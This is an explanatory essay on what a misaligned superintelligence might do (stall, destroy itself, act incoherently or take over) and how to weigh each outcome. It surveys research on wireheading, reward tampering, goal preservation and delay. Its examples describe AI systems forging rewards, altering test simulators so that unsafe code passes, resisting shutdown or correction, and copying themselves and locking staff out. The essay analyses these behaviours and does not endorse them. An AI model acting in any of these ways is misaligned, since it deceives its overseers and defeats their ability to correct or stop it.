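# Whether a misaligned superintelligence would stall, destroy itself or take over, and what each outcome would be worth

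## The possible outcomes and what "value" means here

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Research on its dangers deals largely with misalignment, where the system has goals its makers did not intend, and mostly with how such a system could take power from people. But a misaligned system might also stop doing anything, end its own existence, or behave too erratically to serve any goal. The expected value of building a misaligned superintelligence depends on how likely each of these outcomes is and how good or bad it would be.

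To see the differences, suppose a company trains a superintelligence to run a large chain of hospitals. Doctors enter each recovery in a central register, and the company scores the system by the running total. The company wants healthy patients, but training leaves the system with the slightly different goal of a high total in the register.

In one version of the story, the system discovers that it can write to the register itself. It enters the largest number the field can hold, and after that no action can raise the total. The system then stalls, meaning that it stays switched on but doesn't answer requests from the wards.

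Now suppose that the register subtracts points for deaths, and that the system's goal counts only the points recorded while it is running. It forecasts that the coming years will bring more deaths than recoveries whatever it does. Shutting down for good would give it a score of zero from then on, which is better than a negative score, so it erases its own software. The system could also destroy itself by accident, for instance by rewriting its code to run faster and introducing a fault that stops it from ever restarting.

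The story ends in takeover if the goal is to keep the total high for as long as possible. Because auditors might correct the register or the company might switch the system off, the system copies itself to computers elsewhere, locks the staff out, and secures money and electricity. People lose control of the hospitals and, before long, of most other things.

The system might also have no settled goal. It might discharge patients early on Monday and refuse to discharge anyone on Tuesday, and a second run from the same starting point might produce a third pattern. Its actions could cause serious damage, but they would not be part of a plan.

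The first three versions have nearly the same fault. The outcome depends on whether the total has a ceiling, whether it can fall below zero, and whether the system's goal extends into the future. Knowing that a superintelligence has a wrong goal is therefore not enough to predict what it would do.

In a *stall*, the system keeps existing but stops acting on the world in any consequential way. In *self-destruction*, it ends its own operation, by choice or by mistake. *Incoherence* is behaviour that varies from one attempt to the next and serves no stable goal. In a *takeover*, the system gains lasting control over decisions that people used to make, either against their will or in a way they can't reverse. Handing decisions to AI voluntarily therefore becomes a takeover once nobody can undo it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect competition to push firms into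 such handovers, because slow human decision-making would put them at a disadvantage.

A takeover need not kill anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Even when control can't be regained, outcomes vary in severity, and some would leave people alive but marginal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) lists human extinction as one of several results that would make a takeover a catastrophe, along with humanity's loss of control over its own future.

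### Misalignment, reward and goals

A *misaligned* system has goals, or behaves as if it had goals, that its makers did not intend and would reject. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, so a system could serve its developer faithfully and still work against everyone else. The paper also distinguishes misalignment from loss of control, since good enough safety measures might contain a misaligned system. The hospital company could notice the absurd total, cut the system's access to the register and retrain it. A system is *persistently misaligned* if nobody corrects it, because people do not notice the fault, cannot fix it, or no longer have the power to.

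In the story, the running total in the register serves as both a reward and a utility function. A *reward* is a signal from outside a learning system that engineers use to train or score it, and it shapes the system during training. A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and the finished system aims to make that number as high as possible.

These can differ even when training goes smoothly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the objective engineers write down often captures only part of what they want. For example, developers may train a model to predict the next word when they want a helpful product. Even a perfect score doesn't reveal which goal a system has. In an ordinary hospital, a recovered patient, an empty bed and a higher total tend to arrive together, so a system that aims at any one of them earns much the same reward. Reinforcement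 learning, which is training by trial and reward, favours the behaviour the trainer wants but, as Rendall and colleagues observe, leaves the reason for that behaviour largely unknown.

Researchers disagree about how closely the final goal follows the reward. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, holds that the reward function determines the goal of a system trained by reinforcement learning, at least if a "goal" means no more than a pattern in behaviour. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents do not in general aim at reward, though he limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the system directly towards actions that earned reward. Under the test he proposes, an agent rewarded for eating pizza is a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the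 reward. Ordinary training rarely forces that choice, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The difference matters a great deal for the hospitals, though, because a system that aims at the total can achieve its goal by forging it, while one that has come to aim at empty beds gains nothing from forgery and might turn sick people away.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle accompany almost any final goal. Even a superintelligence could therefore care about a number in a register. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a system could apply that skill to counting grains of sand or to curing disease.

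The thesis has critics. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the scenario of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips as highly unrealistic, because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Other philosophers have argued that whatever makes a mind good at reasoning in general would also make it good at moral reasoning, so it would see that its goal was pointless. Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and still want only paperclips. It might also be able to revise its goal but have no motive to, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. He leaves open whether engineers could train very broad abilities no matter which reward they used. If they could not, the range of likely goals would be narrower than the range of possible ones.

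This reply seems sound, but it defends only a claim about what is possible. Bostrom does not say that strange goals are probable. He also allows exceptions, one of which bears directly on the endings above, since a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

Bostrom's other thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same things, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences do not establish a version of the thesis strong enough to support the usual warnings. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

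### Early and late stops

The outcomes can also follow one another. The hospital system could take over, run the economy for thirty years, and only then find a way to write the maximum into its register permanently. It would be doing the same thing as in the first version of the story, but the consequences would be far worse.

An *early stop* is a stall or self-destruction that comes before the system has taken control or become indispensable. After an early stop, the company loses its investment and the doctors go back to their old procedures. A *late stop* comes after people have lost control to the system or come to depend on it to survive.

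Growiec and Prettner include the late stop among their routes to disaster. They picture a fully automated world in which the AI has replaced human-made machines with factories and specialised computers that people can neither operate nor maintain. The AI then stops, perhaps because it has modified itself to receive unlimited reward, or because it expects negative utility from then on and switches itself off. People must rebuild through their own physical and mental labour, possibly from a primitive level of technology and in the middle of violent conflict. Whether humanity could recover would depend, they write, on the state of the world when the system stops. In a footnote, they classify an early stop differently. A system that tampers with its reward at once has not yet harmed anyone, so they place it with the futures in which no takeover occurs.

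People could become this dependent without any takeover. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that disruption by AI can take this ability away from people even if no AI acquires it. They also summarise the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between domination (AI systems actively exercise power over people), incapacitation (they undermine people's power to acquire desirable things) and disenfranchisement (they play the key role in determining humanity's future). If the hospitals have trained no doctors for a generation, a sudden stall would leave patients without care. That would be incapacitation, even though the system never seized anything and nobody would be in charge.

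A harm can outlast the misaligned goal that caused it. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale that grades losses of control by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and by how difficult the consequences are to interrupt. A loss of control that ends in a late stop could rank high on both counts, even though the system is no longer running.

### Three senses of value

"Value" has at least three meanings in this subject, and an argument that slides between them can go badly wrong.

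The narrowest sense of "value" is *usefulness to the owner*, meaning what the system earns or gets done for whoever runs it. A stalled hospital system has no such value, but people might still be much better off with it than with one that does brilliant work for years while it prepares a takeover. An obedient system could also be bad for humanity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that human control of a highly capable AI would concentrate power to an unparalleled degree in the hands of whoever controlled it.

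*Human-centred value* is how good an outcome is for people alive now and their descendants. Growiec and Prettner measure something close to this with a standard formula from economics:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C(t)) · M(t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

Here C(t) is human consumption at time t, and the function u converts it into wellbeing. M(t) is the probability that humanity still exists at that time. The factor e^(−ρt) reduces the weight of later years at a rate ρ. The formula adds up human wellbeing over the whole future, allowing for the chance that humanity no longer exists. It does not include the wellbeing of animals or AI systems.

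*Impartial value* is how good an outcome is counting every being that matters morally, including AI systems. It can differ from human-centred value even in the case of human extinction. Dung remarks that if extinction were morally good, a morally adequate superintelligence might bring it about. He does not claim that extinction would be good. The remark shows only that an outcome that is good for humanity is not, by definition, good overall.

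Rendall and colleagues stress that an AI could endanger people without having any subjective experiences, because the danger comes from its strategic ability. But whether the AI is conscious, in the sense of having such experiences, could enormously change the impartial value of a takeover, because a conscious AI could enjoy or suffer the result.

### Expected value and the baseline

The expected value of building the system combines the outcomes in one number. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value:

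EV = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ

The listed outcomes must exclude one another and cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to 1. A takeover that lasts and a takeover after which the system later stops are therefore separate outcomes. The probability of the second is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance that the system later stops, given that it has taken over.

Growiec and Prettner arrange their scenarios as a tree of this sort. Let a be the probability that an AI able to outperform people at all economically valuable work arrives within some period, b the probability that it takes over if it arrives, and c the probability that it is misaligned if it takes over. The path through all three has probability a × b × c, or one in eight if each is a half. They add another path to disaster, in which an AI begins with good goals but cannot correct them when circumstances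 change. Both paths count as "doom", which covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment. That category is coarse for calculating expected value, because the two outcomes may have very different values.

Each V also has to be measured against a baseline. Growiec and Prettner compare their takeover scenarios with a future in which AI never takes over and poses no risk of extinction. In that future, human decisions hold economic growth to its historical pace, which they put at 1.75% a year. W₀ denotes welfare in that future. They set utility after extinction to zero, so immediate extinction is worth 0 on their scale and −W₀ relative to the baseline.

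Subtracting the same baseline from the value of every outcome doesn't change their order, but the choice of baseline decides which ones count as losses. Compared with a future that people govern, an early stop of the hospital system is worth about zero, or slightly less once the company has paid for the failed project. The same stop is a large loss compared with a future in which a well-behaved superintelligence cures most diseases, and a large gain compared with a takeover. For deciding whether to build the system at all, the natural baseline is the future that people would otherwise govern. If V is measured from that baseline, building is the better bet when EV is positive and the worse one when it is negative.

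## Stalling by tampering with its own reward

*Wireheading* is obtaining maximum reward by altering the reward signal or its source instead of doing the task. The term goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food. The hospital system that writes the largest possible number into its own register does something similar. If every superintelligence eventually did this, a wrong goal might matter less than it seems, because the system would stop acting on the world once it was clever enough to change its own score.

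### A puzzle with a shortcut

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that any superintelligence designed by people will end up inert. His example is a sliding-block puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap on a 3×3 grid. A tile next to the gap can slide into it, and the aim is to put the numbers in order. A program searches through the possible sequences of moves and picks the one with the highest utility:

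u(S) = 100 − n if the grid S is in order, and −n if it is not

Here n is the number of steps taken so far, so the program loses a point for every step. The shortest solution in the example takes two steps, so the best score without tampering is 98.

Menezes then adds one more action to the search. The program can replace its utility function with one that returns infinity for every arrangement of the tiles. No sequence of moves can beat that, so the program makes the replacement and leaves the tiles where they are, because it has nothing more to gain from any action.

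He thinks this generalises to every system that maximises a utility function. Engineers could try to lock the function away, but a superintelligence could, by definition, get round the lock in a way its designers had not thought of. It might also talk a person into changing the function. He exempts systems that arise through evolution, because any variant that loses the tendency to persist dies out. He also believes better locks would make a designed superintelligence more dangerous.

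The AI researcher Joscha Bach has made much the same point as a joke. According to his "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, a superintelligent AI won't bother with any task that is harder than hacking its own reward function. Bach didn't offer this as a proof, and nobody has proved it. But the joke includes a condition that is easy to miss in the puzzle, that the hack has to be easier than the task. Suppose the replacement function could return at most 100, still minus the number of steps, and took five steps to install. Tampering would then score 95, and solving the puzzle would score 98. A superintelligence would find both hacking and honest work easier than we do, so we can't tell from its intelligence alone which it would choose.

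This is only a partial defence, because most real tasks are ongoing. If the program faced a new two-step puzzle every day and the hack lasted, tampering would give the higher total by the third day (95 + 100 + 100 = 295, against 3 × 98 = 294).

A bigger problem is that the argument about locks supports only the claim that a superintelligence *could* change its utility function. Whether it *would* depends on how it scores the branch of the search in which it makes the change. Menezes scores that branch with the new function, but he doesn't defend this choice, and his conclusion depends on it.

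### The delusion box

A system can also leave its utility function alone and falsify the function's inputs. Ring and Orseau study this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. At each step, the agent chooses a program d for the box, and an observation o from the world reaches the agent as d(o). At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

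They ask which of four idealised agents would use the box. The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. Each maximises something different.

The first is a reinforcement-learning agent, whose observations include a reward between 0 and 1. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Let P be the probability that it assigns to the existence of a delusion box, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Trying the box is worth at least P per step. Honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), because even in a world without a box the reward can't exceed 1. Trying the box is therefore certain to be better whenever

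P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent tampers once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. When the average is 0.98, the formula guarantees tampering only once the agent is about 98% sure. An agent that already does its task almost perfectly has little to gain from tampering, so a small doubt that the box exists can be enough to stop it.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and it prefers to get there sooner, so it uses the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it uses the box to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as possible. It has no lasting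 use for the box because it can't learn about the outside world from observations it has made up.

Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. The arguments still make the inertness argument look too broad, because people could design a knowledge-seeking agent as well as any other, and it would keep investigating the world. The other three agents tamper because what they maximise depends on their observations rather than on the state of the world.

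### Judging a new goal by the old one

An agent that cares about the world has a reason to refuse the shortcut in the puzzle. If it wants the tiles in order, replacing its utility function will leave them out of order, which is bad by the standards it has when it decides. It might know that its future self would be content and still not count this in favour of the change.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize this objection in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that makes the agent's utility function return 1 whatever happens. The agent weights utility t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 that determines how much it cares about later utility.

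A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that time. It enters the command because doing so earns 1 at every step, which gives the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). A *realistic* agent scores the whole future with its present utility function and correctly predicts how a change would affect its later behaviour. It leaves the command alone because a future self that got full marks for any move would lose games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal plan, any later version of itself that it creates will also act optimally by the original utility function. They also prove that switching to the constant function is always optimal for a hedonistic agent.

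Menezes's puzzle solver is a hedonistic agent. His conclusion follows for such agents, but he presents it as a fact about designed superintelligence in general.

Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem for realistic agents covers changes to the utility function but not changes to the information the function receives. The realistic chess player won't rewrite its goal, but it might rewrite the chess program to report a win after every game. If its goal is to receive reward, forging the reward fully achieves that goal. The hospital system could likewise stall on its first day by forging its reward, without ever changing its goal.

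One remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world. The agent would then count the patients who have recovered in that model, and it would know that a forged entry does not cure anyone. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls this the natural way to avoid wireheading. This approach requires an accurate model, but he replies that an agent with a bad model would run into much simpler trouble anyway, such as picking up a pistol it had classified as a hair dryer. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose a related rule for reinforcement learning, under which the agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function.

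These proposals describe what engineers should aim for, but they don't show what a system actually wants after ordinary training, which is what Dung and Turner disagree about. If Turner is right, the stall becomes less likely.

An agent that won't swap its goal for an easier one also has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers when they try to correct it. The refusal to change goals that prevents this kind of stall would therefore also help to keep a misaligned system misaligned.

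Tampering can also be partial. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The second step is wireheading by most definitions, but the agent is still running the grid, now with a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. If it had done nothing, the company would have been no worse off than before. Tampering ends in a stall only if it satisfies all of the system's objectives. When a reward has several sources, the system might be able to improve some of them only by continuing to act.

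### Does rationality require keeping a goal?

The steps above show that agents built in a particular way keep their goals. Steve Omohundro argued for a more general claim in 2008, that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it. Bostrom includes the same tendency in his instrumental convergence thesis.

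In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality demands this. They rely on a narrow idea of *means-rationality*, which requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. It does not require the agent to have any particular goals or to assess whether its goals are worth having. An agent that drops a goal stops taking the means to it, but by then the goal is no longer the agent's. They conclude that the agent never fails to pursue a goal while it has it.

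A critic in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* tests this on a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press the button. On the second day she has no interest in blue walls, so leaving the wall unfinished is not irrational. The critic replies that she made her mistake on the first day, when she still wanted a blue wall but chose not to keep the goal, even though keeping it was necessary to get one.

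Southan and his co-authors anticipate this reply, which they call the *delay objection*. They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to give up something she will need, such as her paint. But they make an exception for giving up the goal itself, because she can then fail only after she no longer has the goal.

There is no need to settle every use of the word "rational" to see where this exception goes wrong for planning agents.

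An agent that plans compares the futures open to it before it acts and picks the one that looks best at that moment. If Marian compares them by the colour of the wall, she presses the button.

Much of the dispute depends on an ambiguity in what it means to have a goal. Another participant in the discussion writes the two readings as formulas. Let V₀ be the agent's present standard, Vₜ its standard at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent could maximise the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) or the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ). The first agent protects its standard, while the second would immediately switch to a very easy one if it could. These are the realistic and hedonistic agents described earlier, and both are consistent.

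Southan, Ward and Semler are therefore right that goal preservation doesn't follow from intelligence, or from having a goal in a minimal sense, but as their critics say, it does follow for an agent that looks ahead and judges the outcomes it foresees by its present goal. One critic observes that planning even two steps ahead gives an agent a reason to keep its goal, whereas a paperclip machine that considers only its next step might change its goal while it is out of wire, because no action would then produce any paperclips.

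The paper supports the stall less than it may appear to. Southan claims that an AI could abandon a goal without failing at instrumental rationality. He says in the discussion that he isn't predicting that an AI would change its goals, and he accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it and that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals. Even if an AI could rationally drop its goal, it would have no particular reason to adopt a trivially easy one. It might keep the goal it has or drift to another demanding one. The stall requires an agent that is drawn to the easy goal, and only the hedonistic rule would draw it there.

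### Protecting the reward

Menezes expects a system that wireheads to do nothing from then on, because he sees no reason to credit designed systems with an instinct for self-preservation. But a system may have reason to protect itself without such an instinct. If its reward arrives step by step, it receives the reward only while it is running and the tampering is intact, and people may want to shut it down and undo the tampering.

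Ring and Orseau reach this conclusion in the second half of their paper, where the environment can overwrite the agent's code. In their simple case, the reinforcement-learning agent either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of zero. With the delusion box, the intact agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, so the best plan for obtaining reward is also the best plan for survival. The agent can stay alert to threats, because it needs to falsify only the reward and can still receive accurate information about everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are worse off, because they have to replace their view of the world with invented observations. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then use the box.

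Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a reason to think that a reward-trained agent would tamper with its reward. People send a reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what that something is. One hypothesis is that it was the state of the world, and another is that it was the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because the agent has received a reward every time people sent one.

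Cohen and Hutter illustrate this in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation and reprinted by The Decoder. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is, and an agent sees the number through a camera. The agent can test whether its reward depends on the box or on the camera image by placing a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. Its reward matches the paper, so it then concentrates on what the camera sees. It could tape a "1" to the lens, but asteroids, cosmic rays or people might still damage the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to reduce that risk a little further. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth if it could gain enough power and would win the contest.

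A small calculation shows when protection is worth the trouble. Suppose a wireheaded system receives a reward of 1 per step and has a discount factor d. After each step, there is a chance h that somebody switches it off for good. The value V of its situation is the reward it gets now plus the discounted value of still being there at the next step:

V = 1 + d(1 − h)V, so V = 1/(1 − d(1 − h))

Suppose the system can reduce h from 0.01 to 0.0001 by seizing its power supply and keeping people out:

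| Discount factor d | Value if h = 0.01 | Value if h = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 91 | about 909 |
| 0.9 | about 9.2 | about 10 |

Protection increases the patient system's value tenfold and the impatient system's by about 9%. If people would switch the system off immediately after a failed attempt, the patient system would gain from trying as long as the chance of failure was below about 90%, and the impatient system only if it was below about 8%. If protection instead required going without reward, at the original level of risk, the patient system would accept up to 208 steps without it, while the impatient system would not accept even one.

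Whether a wireheaded system of this kind has enough at stake to fight therefore depends on its patience, measured in real time rather than in steps. A discount factor of 0.999 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 1,000 steps, which is 17 minutes if the system takes one step per second and almost three years if it takes one per day. A system with a 17-minute horizon has little reason to prepare for an audit next month.

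Patience also affects how far the system would go. With d = 0.999, eliminating the last of the risk would raise the value only from about 909 to 1,000. Without discounting, the value is 1/h, so every tenfold reduction in risk multiplies it by ten. Cohen and Hutter's fortress fits the undiscounted case best. A discounting agent would also accept any extra safety that required no sacrifice, but it would stop making sacrifices for more safety much earlier.

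The calculation assumes that the system values each further step of reward. It doesn't apply if the system has installed a utility function that returns the same number in every state, including those in which it is switched off. That is arguably what happens in the sliding-block puzzle, and such a system would have no reason to resist being switched off. In the worst case Everitt and colleagues consider, the hedonistic agent becomes a "survival agent" whose only goal is to keep receiving its deluded rewards, while in a milder case it is indifferent to being shut down. They leave open exactly which conditions lead to each case.

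A patient system whose reward accumulates would also have reason to delay tampering. If a hospital system expected the company to notice an absurd reward total, it would do better to keep the wards running and the total plausible until nobody could interfere. It might then wirehead and defend itself, which would result in a takeover or a late stall. An early stall is most likely when the system is short-sighted, doesn't expect interference or has nothing more to gain from continuing to run.

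Cohen and colleagues list short-sightedness, or *myopia*, as a possible remedy, along with their concerns about it. One obvious difficulty is that customers would pay less for a myopic system. The owners of a hospital chain, for example, want a system that can plan for the next decade, not just the next few minutes.

### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, looked for a simple form of wireheading in two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence each. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, a standard reinforcement-learning method adjusted the model towards outputs that had earned more reward than the recent average.

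Africa and Ting compared three conditions. In the *Control* condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the *Honest* condition, the model also gave itself a grade between 0 and 1, but the reward was still the external score. In the *Selfgrade* condition, the model's own grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from using the grade as the reward.

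When Llama-3.1-8B graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to around 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The average grade on summaries exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. On film reviews, the Selfgrade gap was only about 0.20. The Honest models inflated their grades little or not at all on reviews and arithmetic.

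More than half of the gap on summaries appeared without any incentive to inflate. Africa and Ting attribute this part to ordinary overconfidence. The scoring method may also contribute, since it measures word overlap with a reference summary and can give a decent summary a low score for using different words. The remaining 0.37 is the better estimate of the effect of controlling the reward.

The result fits the paper's theory, which closely resembles the delusion-box argument. If tampering always yields a reward of 1 and honest work yields at most some lower amount r, tampering is better by at least 1 − r. But the experiment is weak evidence about the models' motives. Training made high grades more common because they brought more reward, and it would have done so whether or not the models represented reward as something to pursue. The models also had no opportunity to protect their grades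 from interference, and they could not stall, because every round required an answer.

Mistral-7B still got about 75% of its arithmetic right in the Selfgrade condition while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and tampering as two sources of reward that add up. That doesn't fit their design very well, since correct answers earned nothing in this condition. A simpler explanation is that the model could already do single-digit arithmetic and nothing in the training discouraged correct answers.

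## Stalling through endless delay, paralysis or refusal to improve

A system can also stall even if its goal and reward are unchanged since training. It might always conclude that acting later is better than acting now, or calculate that its actions make no difference. In a milder kind of stall, it keeps working but declines to become more capable.

### Waiting one more day

Suppose the hospital system has written a program for scheduling operations. It can launch the program only once, and the program improves the longer the system works on it. Launching on day k earns a single reward of (k − 1)/k, which is 0 on day 1, 0.5 on day 2, 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100.

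*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses this reward to show how an unlimited future can make a system delay forever. If the system knows that it will run for m days, its best plan is to launch on day m. If there is no last day, waiting another day always increases the reward a little, so the system never launches. It therefore gets no reward, although it could have come as close to 1 as it liked by launching late enough.

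Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an earlier example, in which an agent that works k days in a row can then take k² days of holiday. It earns reward only while on holiday. An agent with 110 days to live works for 10 and rests for 100, and one with 10,100 days works for 100 and rests for 10,000. An agent that lives forever keeps putting off the holiday and earns nothing, although it could have earned reward on two-thirds of its days by alternating two days of work with four days of holiday.

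The agent in this result never stops working, although Hutter calls the result "Immortal agents are lazy". If that work were acquiring money, computers and electricity for later use, people would see a system that kept expanding, so endless delay is a stall only when the agent needs nothing from the world while it waits.

The usual remedy is to discount later rewards. If the hospital system multiplies the reward by a factor γ for each day of delay, waiting from day k to day k + 1 is worthwhile only while

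1 − γ < 1/k²

With γ = 0.999, the system launches on day 32 and gets a program about 97% as good as the best possible one. Even if it discounts by only one part in a million per day, it launches after roughly 1,000 days.

Even a system with no built-in discounting would behave this way if it might not survive. Hutter notes that a fixed chance of surviving each step has the same effect as a discount factor, so a 0.1% daily risk of shutdown also leads to a launch on day 32. Every real machine faces some risk of this kind. A capable agent could also compare whole plans instead of single days and find that "launch on day one million" beats "never launch" by almost a full point, even though no launch date is best.

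Limiting how far ahead the system looks is a less reliable remedy. Hutter describes an agent with a moving horizon, which plans a fixed number of steps ahead and replans at every step. If the hospital system plans only as far as tomorrow, it finds each day that launching tomorrow would score higher than launching today, so it never launches.

Some discount rules can also make an agent procrastinate. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, a day's delay matters more when the reward is near than when it is far off, so an agent may plan to do a job next week and then put it off when the day comes. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) demonstrated this in a simulated agent. With the ordinary fixed discount factor γ, the agent's later choices match its earlier plan.

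Discounting can also fail if the stakes grow quickly. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a coin game that starts with winnings of $2. At each turn the agent may quit or flip, and if it gets tails on turn k, it loses its winnings and pays a further k dollars. If heads triples the winnings, quitting on the first turn is worth $2 and flipping is worth $2.50 on average. On the second turn, quitting is worth $6 and flipping $8. Flipping looks better on every turn, so the agent keeps flipping until it gets tails and loses its winnings. A 0.1% discount per turn wouldn't stop it, but an upper limit on utility would, because another flip could add little once its utility neared the limit.

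Developers would quickly notice a system that never launched anything, and training would work against endless delay, which never earns a reward to reinforce it. Ordinary tasks seldom include bets like the coin game, so a weakness for them could last longer but would rarely cause a stall.

### Trusting a later self

An agent can also put a task off because it expects a later version of itself to do it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the *procrastination paradox*. Their agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, at the next step it will either press it or have proved that a later version will. Either would achieve its goal, so it concludes that it can safely wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the button is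 never pressed.

According to a comment on the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, the mistake is that each version relies on the next to press the button, but nothing guarantees that any version will. In a finite universe the chain of versions has to end, so the argument for waiting fails at the last step. It also fails if the designers build in an ordering of successors that can't go on forever.

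Fallenstein and Soares were studying a cautious agent, which takes an action other than its default only if it can prove that the action is at least as good. This rule also applies to rewriting its own code. To approve a new version of itself, the agent needs to believe that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same system of logic, this amounts to the system proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is fine to leave the button for later.

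Without that self-trust, the agent falls back on its default and presses the button. But it also can no longer justify rewriting itself, even when the change is obviously safe. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb.

One way around the problem is to use a stack of logical systems, each of which can prove the one below it reliable. An agent that starts at level seven can approve seven rewrites before it runs out of levels. Fallenstein and Soares consider an unending sequence of systems more promising, where each can prove the next reliable for a restricted class of claims, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". They still regarded a fully satisfying solution as an open problem. *Vingean Reflection*, an online overview of the subject, describes one design that is subject to the paradox and a modified version that avoids it.

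Fallenstein and Soares accept that real agents won't reason about the physical world by formal proof alone. But they expect similar problems with other kinds of reasoning, and point out that a design using probabilities instead of proofs ran into almost the same paradox. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard doubts that proof deserves such a central place. He argues that any proof about the environment depends on assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation.

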